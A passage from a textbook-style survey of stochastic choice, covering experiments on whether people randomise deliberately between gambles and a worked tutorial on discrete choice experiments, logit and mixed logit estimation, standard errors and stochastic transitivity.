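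Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, reply that people switch because they are close to indifferent. Agranov and Ortoleva had argued that differences in expected utility explained little of the switching once they controlled for whether a pair was hard or easy. But they had chosen as hard the pairs on which people in a pilot study split about evenly and answered slowly, and both are signs that two options are close in value. The average payoffs differed by 15 to 60 tokens in the easy pairs and by at most 7.25 in the hard ones. With no pairs in between, the label "hard" contains nearly all the information about closeness, so a regression that includes both can't separate their effects.

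Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked 103 students in Zurich to choose between the two options in each of 37 pairs, 30 of them new. Each pair appeared four times, far apart. They estimated each student's attitude to risk from 20 other questions, so the measure of how close two options were in utility didn't come from the answers it had to explain. Students varied their answers in 50% of cases for the hard pairs, 16% for the new pairs and 1.5% for the easy ones. Across the 37 pairs, the correlation between consistency and the size of the utility difference was 0.71.

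One exception was a pair in which the first gamble dominated the second. Their utilities were close, yet only four of the 103 students varied their answers. Fechner models have the same problem with dominated gambles. The result suggests that close utilities make people vary their answers only when they have something to trade off.

The students then openly chose a mixture for each of the 37 pairs by picking one of five urns. Each urn held four balls, and a draw from it decided which gamble they would play. An urn with three A balls and one B ball corresponded to choosing A three times out of four, so every pattern of repeated answers had a matching urn. The students chose a mixed urn in 25% of cases, and did so more often when the gambles were close in value.

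If people had varied their earlier answers to get the mixture they wanted, the urns they picked should match those answers. In the 945 cases where a student picked a mixed urn, its proportions matched the earlier answers exactly only 15% of the time. A student who tossed a mental coin for each answer, with the right odds for the urn, would match it only about 40% of the time and would give four identical answers about 25% of the time. The students had given four identical answers in 61% of these cases.

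The two kinds of mixing are still related. Students picked a mixed urn in 51% of the cases where their earlier answers had varied, and in 19% of the others. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute both kinds of mixing to close choices, which make people waver and also make them happy to let an urn decide. Their data fit this explanation but don't rule out that a minority of the varied answers were deliberate.

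### What a coin toss is worth to people

In a second experiment, 225 people recruited online could use a free coin toss to make any of their choices. On half the trials, a "tax" halved all the payoffs, which brought the two gambles closer in utility. People took the toss in 4.7% of untaxed choices and 5.5% of taxed ones. The difference is statistically reliable and in the predicted direction, but closeness may not be the reason. Use of the coin rose more in the easy pairs, from 4.2% to 8.7%, than in the hard ones, from 4.7% to 6.2%. The easy pairs were still far from indifference after the tax, so people may have cared less about choosing when less money was at stake.

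The third experiment varied the price of the toss. Its 221 participants took the coin 11.9% of the time when it was free, 5.9% when it cost 10 pence, and just under 4% when it cost 30 or 50 pence. The rate across all paid tosses was 4.5%, and 165 participants never took a paid toss.

The other 56 participants, or 25%, paid for a toss at least once, which is close to the 29% in Agranov and Ortoleva's 2017 experiment. Both experiments suggest that perhaps a quarter of people will pay to randomise, and that they do so rarely. Inconsistent answers were much more common. In the third experiment, answers varied in 32% of cases when no coin was available. People who varied their answers more were not noticeably more likely to use the coin (the correlation was 0.07).

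Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also asked participants to explain their choices. About 90% said they had noticed that questions were repeated, and 84% of those said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who hadn't tried, 12 described changing their minds and ten described hedging or something like it. These answers are weak evidence, because people often explain their own behaviour badly after the fact. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that most switching is deliberate. So is their contrast with the 2017 study, in which most participants said they had varied their choices on purpose.

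### Newer experiments on each side

Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the 2017 design with new gambles and 109 students in Rome. Answers varied in 34% to 38% of cases when the repeats were far apart and in 20% to 27% when they came in a row. Manghi and colleagues attribute the difference to inattention and treat the remaining variation as deliberate.

This split isn't reliable. The students saw each pair four times in the first phase and three times in the second, so the second phase gave them fewer chances to switch. Someone who picks the same gamble 90% of the time, with each choice independent of the last, will give varying answers in 34% of sets of four and 27% of sets of three, with no change in behaviour. Switching when a pair is repeated in a row can also be unintentional. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that a person who evaluates the gambles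 afresh each time, as in evidence-accumulation models, can reach different answers even seconds apart.

Manghi and colleagues add that people switch when the eye-catching features of the gambles conflict. In one pair, the second gamble had twice the first one's chance of the top prize, but it was also the only one that could pay nothing. They argue that people switch to try the high prize now and then, and that closeness in average payoff doesn't matter. It didn't matter in their first analysis, but once they added a measure of conflict, pairs with a larger difference in average payoff produced reliably less switching. Their formula also makes switching more likely when the weighted advantages of the two gambles nearly cancel, that is, when the choice is close.

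Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, had 49 students in California answer the 2017 questions while a computer recorded the path of the mouse. A path that bends towards the rejected option suggests that the person was torn. When repeats of a question came in a row, the path bent on the first answer and was much straighter afterwards, as if the students had settled on a plan. When repeats were far apart, it bent about as much every time. On the hard questions, students who varied their answers in one setting were not reliably more likely to vary them in the other. With only 49 students, the study could have missed a moderate link, but the result gives little support to the idea that one motive produces both kinds of switching.

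*Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) provides the most direct test of a taste for mixtures. Its 900 participants first made a mixture from each of 12 pairs of gambles, either with a slider or by answering the same question ten times. They could then divide their choice between that mixture and one of the original gambles.

Suppose someone uses the slider to put 70% on gamble A and 30% on gamble B, and is then offered a choice between that mixture and A. If they chose the mixture because they like it best, they should now put everything on it. If the 70% only shows that they like A somewhat more than B, the mixture is worth less to them than A, and they should lean towards A. About half of the mixtures made with the slider put some weight on each gamble. When Adeney tested these, fewer than 15% of the answers fitted a taste for mixtures, while 76% fitted a leaning towards the gamble that the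 person had favoured before.

The 76% is only modestly above the 60% to 69% that people would have produced by moving the slider at random. The low figure for a taste for mixtures is more informative, since random answers would have produced 18%. But some participants may not have recognised their own mixture. In a group told that it would be on offer, 23.7% of the answers fitted a taste for mixtures, more than chance would produce. People also put less weight on gambles with more possible prizes. A mixture usually has more prizes than its parts, so this may have hidden some of the taste for mixing.

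### An experiment that could settle it

Both sides accept that some people randomise deliberately when a researcher offers them a coin or an urn, and that people do this mostly when neither option is clearly better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call the switching in consecutive repeats convincing evidence of a preference for randomising, although they suspect that announcing the repeats may also have encouraged people to vary their answers. The two sides disagree about the much larger body of evidence from studies that repeat a question without warning.

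An experiment on that question would combine the designs of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues and Adeney. Participants would choose from each pair of options perhaps ten times, with the repetitions far apart. If someone picked A seven times, the researcher would offer them a choice between A, B and a draw that gives A with a 70% chance and B otherwise. The researcher would describe the draw plainly and make its prizes a few cents smaller, so that someone indifferent between A and B would have no reason to take it. Participants would also have to face this three-way choice several times.

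Someone who varied their answers to get a mixture should choose the draw nearly every time, because it gives them in one step the mixture they had been building over ten answers. Someone whose answers varied through noise should choose A most often and scatter their other choices over the remaining two options.

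## Fitting a choice model to survey answers

An experimenter who offers one person the same gamble many times can estimate a choice probability by counting the person's choices. Most applied researchers can't do this, because they want to know how patients or travellers would choose between options that may not exist yet, and each person will answer only a few questions. They usually run a discrete choice experiment, in which respondents pick one option from each of a series of cards, and then look for the utilities that best explain all the answers together.

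Jordan Louviere, David Hensher and George Woodworth developed the method in transport and market research in the early 1980s. It is now common in health research. In *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics*, Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues (2025) counted 1,279 such surveys published between 2018 and 2023, most of them run online.

### Features and levels

Suppose a health service wants to know how much patients would pay for a shorter wait. The features are the price of a visit and the waiting time, and the levels are the values each can take, such as £10, £20 and £30 for the price. Real surveys usually have more features. Sabin, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2026, *Stated preferences in the Iranian health system*) reviewed 30 health surveys, which had six features on average.

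Interviewing the people who face the choice is the best way to avoid leaving out something important, but researchers often skip it. Of the 30 Iranian surveys, 25 drew their features from earlier literature and 24 from experts, but only five used interviews and four used focus groups. The problem extends beyond Iran. Loria-Rebolledo, Watson and colleagues found in *Over 30 Years of Discrete Choice Experiment Studies in Health Economics* that the share of surveys using qualitative work to choose features was smaller in recent years than in earlier reviews.

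*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of health tools that use AI. Designers included usability features, such as how a tool presents its results, more often than any other type. Effectiveness ranked first in importance to respondents in 17 of 30 applications, while presentation format ranked last in nine. Designers have to include a feature in a survey to learn that it matters little, but each one takes up space on the card that another could have used.

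The levels need to be realistic and far enough apart to affect choices, which a pilot survey can check. *Attribute Preferences for Somatostatin Analogues in Neuroendocrine Tumours (NETs)*, an Australian study of treatments for a rare cancer, started with a range of 6 to 72 months without the disease getting worse and narrowed it to 5 to 55 months after the pilot. Only 16 of the 30 Iranian surveys had a pilot.

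### Choice cards

The number of possible cards grows quickly with the number of features and levels. A clinic described by three features with three levels each and one with two levels can take 54 forms. *Efficient and Accessible Discrete Choice Experiments* (2025) notes that 54 options make 1,431 different pairs, far too many for a survey, so researchers select a small subset.

The traditional approach is an orthogonal design, in which the levels of each feature vary independently of the others. If expensive clinics always had short waits, nobody could tell whether a respondent who avoided them disliked the price or didn't mind waiting. *Computing Nash equilibria for product design* (2025) adds that each level should appear equally often, and that the options on a card should share as few levels as possible, because a feature that is the same for both options can't affect the choice between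 them.

Efficient designs also use a guess about the answers. In a two-option logit, the information from one answer is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of choosing one of the options. This is 0.25 when respondents split evenly and about 0.05 when 95% of them agree, so for the same differences in features, about five answers to the lopsided card give as much information as one answer to the even card. The most common criterion, D-efficiency, combines the precision of all the coefficients in one number. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) explains that a D-efficient design minimises the volume of the region in which the true coefficients probably lie.

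The researcher needs rough coefficients, called priors, to predict *P* before running the survey. *Evaluating Electric Micro-Mobility Related Mode Choice Stated Preferences* (2025) took them from a pilot with 145 people, then generated 60 cards, divided them into blocks of six and showed each respondent one block. In *Patient preferences for pancreatic cancer treatment (PERSEUS)*, the first priors came from rankings by patients and experts, and the researchers optimised the design again after 109 patients had answered. Bad priors make the estimates less precise but don't bias them if the model is right. Readers still need to know the priors to judge a design, but Loria-Rebolledo and colleagues found that most surveys with D-efficient designs didn't report them.

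Blocks also limit fatigue. *Exploring Relative Preferences for HIV Service Features Using Discrete Choice Experiments* gives 8 to 16 cards per person as the usual range and notes that 20 can tire respondents. The Iranian surveys averaged 11.

### An option to refuse

A patient who dislikes both clinics can stay at home. If the card doesn't offer this option, the survey measures only which clinic people prefer, not how many would go to either.

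A health service can greatly overestimate demand for a clinic if its survey doesn't let respondents choose to stay at home. Suppose 60% of respondents choose clinic B and 40% choose clinic A when they have to pick one. If staying at home is exactly as attractive as B, the logit predicts that 37.5% will choose B, 37.5% will stay at home and 25% will choose A.

*Designing Unforced Choice Experiments to Inform Health Care Decision Making* (2019) argues that a survey should include the options that people really face. Few surveys do. Only two of the 30 Iranian surveys let people refuse. In Merlo, van Driel and Hall (2020), *Systematic review and validity assessment of methods used in discrete choice experiments*, 25 of 34 surveys of primary care staff forced a choice, and most of those gave no justification. The review of HIV services, however, describes refusal options as discouraged because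 they can affect the estimates.

A tired respondent can tick "neither" to avoid a hard comparison, and a refusal doesn't show how the person ranks the two clinics. Researchers can get both kinds of information by asking which clinic the person prefers and then whether they would actually go there. A forced choice alone is reasonable only when people can't refuse in real life, or when the researcher wants to estimate trade-offs but not demand.

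### The likelihood, worked by hand

Suppose the survey has two cards. On both, clinic A costs £10 and has a 30-minute wait, and clinic B has a 10-minute wait. Clinic B costs £20 on one card and £30 on the other. Each card goes to a different group of 100 people. When B costs £20, 60 people choose it, and when it costs £30, 40 do.

Let each pound lower a clinic's measured utility by *c* and each minute of waiting lower it by *w*. Clinic B saves 20 minutes, so its utility advantage is 20*w* − 10*c* on the first card and 20*w* − 20*c* on the second. The logit converts these advantages into the probabilities of choosing B, *P*₁ and *P*₂.

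The likelihood, the probability that the model gives to all the answers received, is here the product of 200 probabilities:

*P*₁⁶⁰ × (1 − *P*₁)⁴⁰ × *P*₂⁴⁰ × (1 − *P*₂)⁶⁰.

The product of so many probabilities is extremely small, so researchers add up their logarithms instead. The same coefficients maximise both the product and the sum, and a few trial values show how the search for them works.

| *c* (per pound) | *w* (per minute) | Predicted share for B at £20 | Predicted share for B at £30 | Log-likelihood |
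|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | −138.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 62% | 50% | −136.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 55% | 31% | −136.9 |
| 0.081 | 0.061 | 60% | 40% | −134.6 |

The first row is a model in which everybody tosses a coin, with a log-likelihood of 200 × ln 0.5. The last row is the best possible, because the likelihood is highest when the predicted shares equal the observed ones. With two cards and two coefficients, the model can match both shares exactly. A share of 60% requires a utility advantage of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and a share of 40% requires −0.405:

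20*w* − 10*c* = 0.405

20*w* − 20*c* = −0.405

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 10*c* = 0.811, so *c* is 0.081 and *w* is 0.061. The log-likelihood is 2 × (60 ln 0.6 + 40 ln 0.4) = −134.6. This is 4.0 higher than for coin tossing, so these answers are about 56 times as probable under the fitted model as under coin tossing.

Real surveys have far more cards than coefficients, so no set of coefficients matches every share, and a computer has to search for the set that fits best. The log-likelihood of a simple logit has only one peak, but more complicated models can produce several. Hess, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical significance in choice modelling*, warn that software stops at a lower peak more often than most analysts suspect. Starting the search from several points helps to catch this.

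### What the coefficients mean

Each extra minute of waiting lowers utility by 0.061 and each extra pound of cost lowers it by 0.081, so a minute is worth 0.061/0.081, or £0.75. The raw answers give the same value. Respondents would split evenly if clinic B cost £25, halfway between the two prices, and they would then be paying £15 more to save 20 minutes, or £0.75 a minute. This value comes from hypothetical choices, in which nobody actually pays.

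Neither coefficient is very informative on its own. The effect of a £1 price rise depends on how close the choice is, so the 0.081 can't be read as a fall in demand. Raising B's price by £1 lowers its share by about two percentage points when the share is 60%, but by less than one point when it is 90%.

Researchers can't compare coefficients from two surveys directly either, because the scale multiplies them, as with the younger and older commuters. If 55 of 100 people in a second town chose B at £20 and 45 of 100 did at £30, the coefficients would be 0.040 per pound and 0.030 per minute. Both are half those in the first town, so a minute would still be worth £0.75. A longer or more confusing questionnaire could explain the smaller coefficients as well as weaker tastes could.

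Joffre Swait and Louviere proposed a formal way to compare two surveys in 1993. The researcher fits a separate model to each survey, then one model in which both surveys share coefficients but can have different scales. If the shared model's log-likelihood is almost as high as the separate models' combined log-likelihood, the two groups have similar trade-offs and differ mainly in noise. The test is easy to run, but Zhang and colleagues found that researchers rarely looked at differences in scale.

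### What ends up in the error term

Some respondents will imagine details the card doesn't mention, such as clinic A being near their home or B having friendlier staff. If these guesses are unrelated to price or waiting time, they add to the random part of utility. The choices then look noisier, and both coefficients shrink while their ratio stays about the same.

Omitted features bias the estimates more when people infer them from the features on the card. Suppose respondents assume that a more expensive clinic gives better care, which adds 0.4 to clinic B's utility. Then waiting time accounts for only 0.82 of the 1.22 units that the model attributed to 20 minutes. The true value of a minute is £0.50, and the £0.75 estimate also includes what respondents would pay for the better care they assume. This error can't be detected from the two cards, because clinic B is both faster and more expensive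 on each of them. A card on which the more expensive clinic saved less time would help to separate the effect of waiting time from that of assumed quality.

Fatigue and carelessness also go into the error term, and their effect depends on what people do when they stop paying attention. Suppose 20 of every 100 respondents tick at random, so ten of them pick B on each card. The 80 attentive people must have chosen B 50 times at £20 (62.5%) and 30 times at £30 (37.5%). The attentive group's coefficients are about a quarter larger than those fitted to all 100 respondents, but the group still values a minute at £0.75.

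Suppose the 20 careless people always tick the first clinic listed, which is A. The attentive people chose B 75% of the time at £20 and 50% at £30. Both of their coefficients are 0.11, so they value a minute at £1.00, and the survey's estimate is a quarter too low. Shuffling which clinic comes first makes the careless people's ticks random. Shuffling the order of the cards keeps fatigue from always affecting the same comparisons. Only 14 of the 27 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed reported on randomisation.

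### Checking attention

Researchers also try to identify careless respondents. Merlo and colleagues list checks such as repeating a card, looking for people who always tick the same side or finish too quickly, and adding a card on which one option is better in every respect. In *Consumer Preference and Willingness to Pay for Nutraceuticals to Prevent Cardiovascular Diseases*, each Thai respondent saw six ordinary cards and one with an obviously better product.

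The repeated card is a poor test of attention. Even people who take gambles seriously change 15% to 30% of their answers when asked again, and the clinic model predicts that 48% of people will answer differently the second time they see the £20 card. Removing everyone who changes their answer would leave the people with the strongest preferences and make the sample look less noisy than the public it represents. A card with an obviously better option is a fairer test because attentive people rarely get it wrong, but one such card catches only about half of the people who tick at random between two options.

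The Australian cancer survey had a stated rule for exclusions, which removed 14 people who had finished in under seven minutes, given nonsensical or inconsistent answers, or seemed to have taken part twice. In 28 of Merlo and colleagues' 34 surveys, by contrast, it was unclear whether or why the researchers had removed any answers. The safest practice is to fit the model with and without the suspect respondents and publish both results.

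### Standard errors and sample size

Another sample of 200 people would have given slightly different shares, and so different coefficients. The standard error measures this variation. We calculate it from how steeply the log-likelihood falls on either side of its peak. If the fall is steep, only a narrow range of coefficients fits the answers well, and the standard error is small.

In the clinic example, the standard errors are 0.029 for the price coefficient and 0.023 for the waiting coefficient. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so the price coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.14. The value of a minute is more certain, with a range of £0.58 to £0.92, because the errors in the two coefficients largely move together and cancel when one is divided by the other.

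A design that estimates the coefficients more precisely can therefore estimate the trade-off less precisely. Suppose the second card offered a clinic that cost £20 more than A and saved only 10 minutes. By the D-efficiency criterion, 74 respondents would then give coefficient estimates as precise as 100 would with the original card. But the standard error of the value of a minute would rise from £0.09 to £0.11, because few people would choose the expensive clinic and the card would provide less information about where they are indifferent. Researchers who mainly want to estimate a trade-off should choose the design that estimates it most precisely.

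Standard errors fall with the square root of the number of answers, so the health service would need about 600 answers instead of 200 to know the value of a minute to within 10 pence. Many researchers use a rule of thumb named after the market researcher Bryan Orme. It sets the minimum sample at 500 times the largest number of levels, divided by the number of cards per person and the number of options per card. With four prices, ten cards and two options, this gives 100 people. The rule does not account for how strong the effects are or how precise the answer has to be. Seven of the 30 Iranian surveys used it, and ten reported no method at all. Two used the approach in *Sample Size Requirements for Discrete-Choice Experiments in Healthcare* (de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues, 2015), which is among the few works in this field that cover power, the chance that a test will detect an effect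 of a given size.

### Several answers from one person

The calculation above assumed 200 independent answers from 200 people. Most surveys ask each person several questions, and the basic logit treats ten answers from one person as if they came from ten people. But a person's dislike of waiting, or habit of ticking the first option, will affect every answer they give.

In an extreme case, each of the 200 people answers their card ten times and never changes their mind. The fitted coefficients do not change, but the log-likelihood is ten times as steep. The reported standard error of the price coefficient falls from 0.029 to 0.009, although the researcher has learned nothing more about the population. Real respondents do change their minds, so repeated answers add some information, but less than the model assumes.

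The effect differs between quantities. Suppose 100 people answer both cards. Forty always choose B, 40 always choose A, and 20 choose B at £20 but A at £30. The shares and the coefficients are the same as before. The correct standard error for the value of a minute is now £0.11, while the basic logit still gives £0.09. For the price coefficient, however, the correct standard error is smaller than the logit's, because the researcher can see how the same person responds to both prices.

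One common correction, the robust or "sandwich" standard error, starts by measuring how strongly each person's answers together pull each coefficient up or down. If people answer consistently over several cards, these combined pulls are larger than they would be if the answers were independent, and the standard error increases. Another correction, the bootstrap, draws people at random from the sample, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and refits the model to many such samples. Both corrections have to treat the person as the unit, because treating single answers as the unit would again assume that one person's answers are independent.

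Hess and colleagues fitted a simple logit to 3,438 journeys to work that 358 people made by car, bus, rail, taxi, bicycle or on foot. The robust confidence intervals were between 1.8 and 6 times as wide as the ordinary ones. The interval widened most for the coefficient on time spent outside the vehicle on bus journeys, which was more than eight standard errors from zero by the ordinary calculation but only 1.4 by the robust one. The bootstrap gave similar results.

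Repeated choices probably explain only part of the gap, because robust standard errors also respond to other faults in a model, though they don't repair them. Hess and colleagues recommend building the links between a person's answers into the model where possible, and using robust standard errors even then.

### Statistical significance and practical importance

Researchers usually report whether each coefficient is statistically significant, which by convention means that an estimate at least that far from zero would have a probability below 5% if the true value were zero. Parady and Axhausen (2022), in *Size Matters*, examined how 95 transport papers published between 2014 and 2018 used such tests. In their conclusions, 67% of the papers did not distinguish statistical significance from practical importance. When presenting results, 39% discussed only the signs of effects, not their sizes.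 None considered statistical power.

A highly significant estimate can still be too imprecise to use. Hess and colleagues point out that a coefficient four standard errors from zero easily passes the usual significance test, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to one and a half times the estimate. A range that wide is little help to a government deciding whether to spend billions on a railway. A significant improvement can also be small, as with the clinic model, which is significantly better than coin tossing but raises the typical probability it gives to a respondent's actual answer only from 50% to 51%.

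The opposite mistake is to drop a feature because its coefficient isn't significant, which 24% of the papers reported doing. Suppose the clinic survey had only 20 respondents per card, of whom 12 chose B at £20 and 8 did at £30. The coefficients would be the same, but both would be only about 1.2 standard errors from zero. If the researcher removed waiting time, the price coefficient would fall from 0.081 to 0.008. Patients would seem to care very little about price, because the model would no longer account for the shorter wait that comes with the higher price. A non-significant result for a feature that obviously matters usually means the survey was too small, and the researcher should keep the feature and report the uncertainty.

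Hess and colleagues also criticise tables that mark significant coefficients with stars and leave out the standard errors, because readers can't calculate confidence intervals from stars. They partly blame journal reviewers who ask for stars. In health research, for *A Reporting Checklist for Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, Ride, Goranitis and colleagues (2024) consulted 45 experts on what every paper should report. Nearly all rated it very important to describe the response options, including whether people could refuse. Zhang and colleagues scored their 27 studies on the resulting checklist, and the average study reported 84% of the items. However, only ten stated which effects their design could estimate, so readers of the other 17 couldn't tell whether the design could detect, for example, that patients mind the price less when the wait is long.

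## Telling differences between people from noise within one person

Suppose 50% of people choose clinic A over clinic B in each of two towns. In the first town, everyone tosses a coin each time they choose. In the second town, half the people always choose A and the rest always choose B. Only asking the same people again can separate the two cases, because 50% of people in the first town will give the same answer twice, compared with 100% in the second.

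Real populations lie between these extremes. When half of all answers are A, the share of people who repeat their answer is 50% plus twice the variance of the choice probability across people. A repeat rate of 75% therefore means a variance of 0.125, but very different populations can have that variance. In one, a quarter of people always choose A, a quarter always choose B, and the rest choose at random with equal probability. In another, half the people choose A 85% of the time and the rest choose it 15% of the time. Three answers per person give identical results for both populations. With four answers, 56% of people in the first population would never change their answer, compared with 53% in the second. The sample would need about a thousand people for that gap to reach two standard errors.

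Few surveys repeat a card, but a person's choices on different cards provide similar information to repeats. Someone who dislikes waiting tends to choose the faster clinic on every card, and a model can use this consistency to estimate how much tastes differ between people.

### Mixed logit and latent classes

In a mixed logit, each person has their own coefficients, and the researcher estimates how those coefficients are distributed across the population. If the researcher knew a person's coefficients β, the ordinary logit would give the choice probability. Since the researcher doesn't know them, the model averages the logit over all the values they could take:

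*P*(*j*) = ∫ [e^*V*(*j*, β) / (e^*V*(1, β) + … + e^*V*(*J*, β))] *f*(β) dβ,

where *f*(β) describes how common each set of tastes is. Varotto, Krueger and Bierlaire (2022), in *Modelling travel behaviour*, note that researchers most often assume a normal distribution for *f*.

When one person gives several answers, the model multiplies the logit probabilities before averaging over people, because each person's tastes stay the same throughout. Suppose half of all patients choose the faster clinic 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. A random patient chooses it with probability 50%. The probability that a random patient chooses it on both of two similar cards is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 41%. An ordinary logit, which treats the two answers as independent, gives 25%.

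This example is a latent class model, a mixed logit with a few types of person instead of a continuous range. The researcher chooses the number of classes and estimates each class's coefficients and share of people. Nobody knows in advance which class a person belongs to, but the person's answers provide evidence. A patient who picks the faster clinic once has a 90% chance of belonging to the class that dislikes waiting, so the probability of picking it again rises from 50% to 82%. Varotto and colleagues also describe a version in which the probability of belonging to a class depends on recorded characteristics, such as age or income.

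Differences in taste also reduce the problem of the red and blue buses. Suppose the car's utility is 2 for half of all commuters and −2 for the other half, and every bus has a utility of 0 for everyone. With one bus, half of all commuters drive. If an identical bus in another colour is added, 43% still drive, whereas the ordinary logit predicts 33%. If the car's utilities are 4 and −4, 49% still drive, because hardly anyone was wavering between the car and the bus.

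### Simulated likelihood, step by step

When tastes follow a normal distribution, the average in the formula has no exact solution, so the computer approximates it by simulation. Suppose a respondent sees two cards. On both, clinic B saves 20 minutes compared with clinic A, but it costs £10 more on one card and £20 more on the other. Each extra pound lowers everyone's utility by 0.1, but the effect of a minute's wait, *w*, varies between people. The respondent chooses B on both cards.

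The computer starts with a guess about the population, for example that *w* has a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.04. It draws values of *w* from that distribution. For each draw, it calculates the logit probability of each answer and multiplies the two probabilities. The table uses only four draws to keep the arithmetic short.

| Draw of *w* | Chooses B at £10 extra | Chooses B at £20 extra | Chooses B on both cards |
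|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 12% | 3% |
| 0.04 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| 0.08 | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| 0.12 | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Average | 54% | 34% | 22% |

The simulated probability of this respondent's answers is 22%, the average of the last column. Multiplying the averages of the other two columns gives 18% instead, because it treats the respondent as a new person on each card.

The computer does the same for every respondent and adds up the logarithms to get the simulated log-likelihood. It then tries other means and standard deviations until the total stops rising. It uses the same underlying random numbers for every guess, so the total changes only because the guess has changed. If the guess for the mean rose to 0.08, for instance, the four draws would become 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.14.

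More draws give a better approximation but take longer. Varotto and colleagues recommend sequences that spread the draws evenly over the distribution, such as Halton draws, because they give a smaller error than the same number of ordinary random draws.

### Estimating each person's tastes

The table also shows this respondent's likely taste. Someone with a *w* of 0.12 is about 15 times as likely to choose B on both cards as someone with a *w* of 0. Weighting each draw by the probability in the last column gives an average *w* of 0.094, so this respondent probably values a minute at about £0.94, compared with £0.60 for the average person in the assumed population. The same calculation gives £0.65 for someone who chooses B only when it costs £10 extra, and £0.32 for someone who never chooses B.

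A logit fitted only to the respondent who always chose B has no best estimate of *w*, because a larger *w* always fits the two answers better. Combining the answers with the population distribution avoids this by pulling each person's estimate towards the average, strongly when the person has answered few questions and less as answers accumulate.

Hierarchical Bayes estimates the population and every individual together. The researcher specifies a prior, a distribution that describes what is known about the population's mean and spread before the survey. The computer then alternates between two steps:

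- It holds the population's mean and spread fixed and proposes a new taste for each person. It always accepts a value that is more probable given the person's answers and the population. It accepts a less probable value only some of the time, with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
- It holds everyone's tastes fixed and draws a new mean and spread for the population that are plausible given those tastes.

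For the respondent who chose B twice, a move from 0.04 to 0.08 makes the answers 2.5 times as probable. Because both values are equally common in the population, the computer always accepts this move and accepts the reverse move 40% of the time. After thousands of rounds, it has visited each value in proportion to its probability given the data. The average of the values visited for one person estimates that person's taste, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is.

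Marketing researchers use these individual estimates to decide which customers to target, according to the online course text *Discrete Choice and Bayesian Methods*. Varotto and colleagues report that travel researchers use Bayesian methods much less often than simulated likelihood, probably because Bayesian methods take longer to learn.

### What the assumed distribution can get wrong

A normal distribution has no lower limit, so a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.04 imply that 7% of patients enjoy waiting. Researchers often avoid this by using a lognormal distribution, which allows only positive values but has a long upper tail. With the same mean and standard deviation, the top 1% of patients would value their time at more than £123 an hour, compared with £92 under the normal distribution. These high values become more extreme if the price coefficient varies too, because anyone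 whose price coefficient is close to zero will appear willing to pay an enormous sum to avoid waiting.

The population may also consist of separate groups with different tastes. Suppose *w* is 0.02 for half of all patients and 0.10 for the other half, which again gives a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.04. A private clinic plans to charge £18 extra to save 20 minutes. Half of all patients value the time saved at more than £18, but a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would put the share at 23%. Latent classes would fit this population well, but they would fit badly if tastes varied smoothly, because everyone in a class has the same tastes.

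Researchers often can't tell from the answers which distribution is right. Telling the two populations apart, for example, took four answers from each of a thousand people. The estimates for individuals aren't an independent check, because each depends partly on the assumed distribution. So researchers should fit several distributions and see whether the result they care about changes.

### Differences in noise between people

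Mixed logit normally assumes that everyone's random utility has the same spread. *Dissecting the random component of utility*, a review of research on this assumption, concludes that the spread probably varies between people, and even for one person over time.

Suppose everyone values a minute at £0.75, but half the population is twice as noisy as the rest. The noisier half will have coefficients of 0.04 per pound and 0.03 per minute, and the other half 0.08 and 0.06. A model that lets the two coefficients vary independently will combine them in all four ways. It will imply that a quarter of people value a minute at £1.50 and another quarter at £0.38, although nobody does. Allowing the coefficients to be correlated fixes this error. As with the younger and older commuters, though, it doesn't show whether people with larger coefficients are less noisy or have stronger tastes.

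An experimenter could try to tell weak tastes from noise by giving people a simpler card. If all of a person's coefficients grew by the same factor, noise would be the more likely reason they were small on the original card. Repeating the same questions doesn't help, since someone with weak tastes and someone with a lot of noise change their answers equally often. The distinction matters for advising patients, though not for predicting choices from the same card, because clearer information would help people who are confused but make little difference to people who don't mind which clinic they attend.

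### Majorities that go in circles

Averaging over people can also produce a pattern that no individual has. Three people with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are each consistent, but their majority preferences form the circle described earlier, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

Researchers use stochastic transitivity to test for such circles in choice probabilities. Suppose people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. The three versions of the condition differ in what they require of the choice between A and C:

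- **Weak:** people choose A over C at least half the time.
- **Moderate:** they choose A over C more often than in the less lopsided of the other two choices, unless all three probabilities are equal.
- **Strong:** they choose A over C at least as often as in the more lopsided of the other two choices.

The two-option logit satisfies the strong version because A is at least as far from C on the utility scale as from B. The three people in Condorcet's example violate even the weak version.

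The same thing can happen within one person. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who repeatedly offers an adviser a choice between two meeting places. The adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and picks whichever place is closer to that day's classroom. The choices look irrational when taken together, but the adviser's ranking is consistent on any given day.

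A second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of consistent rankings can produce them. Given the first two figures, A has to beat C at least 80% of the time. This follows from the triangle inequality:

*P*(A over B) + *P*(B over C) − *P*(A over C) ≤ 1.

It is another form of the limit that every random utility model places on choices between three pairs.

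### Tversky's gambles

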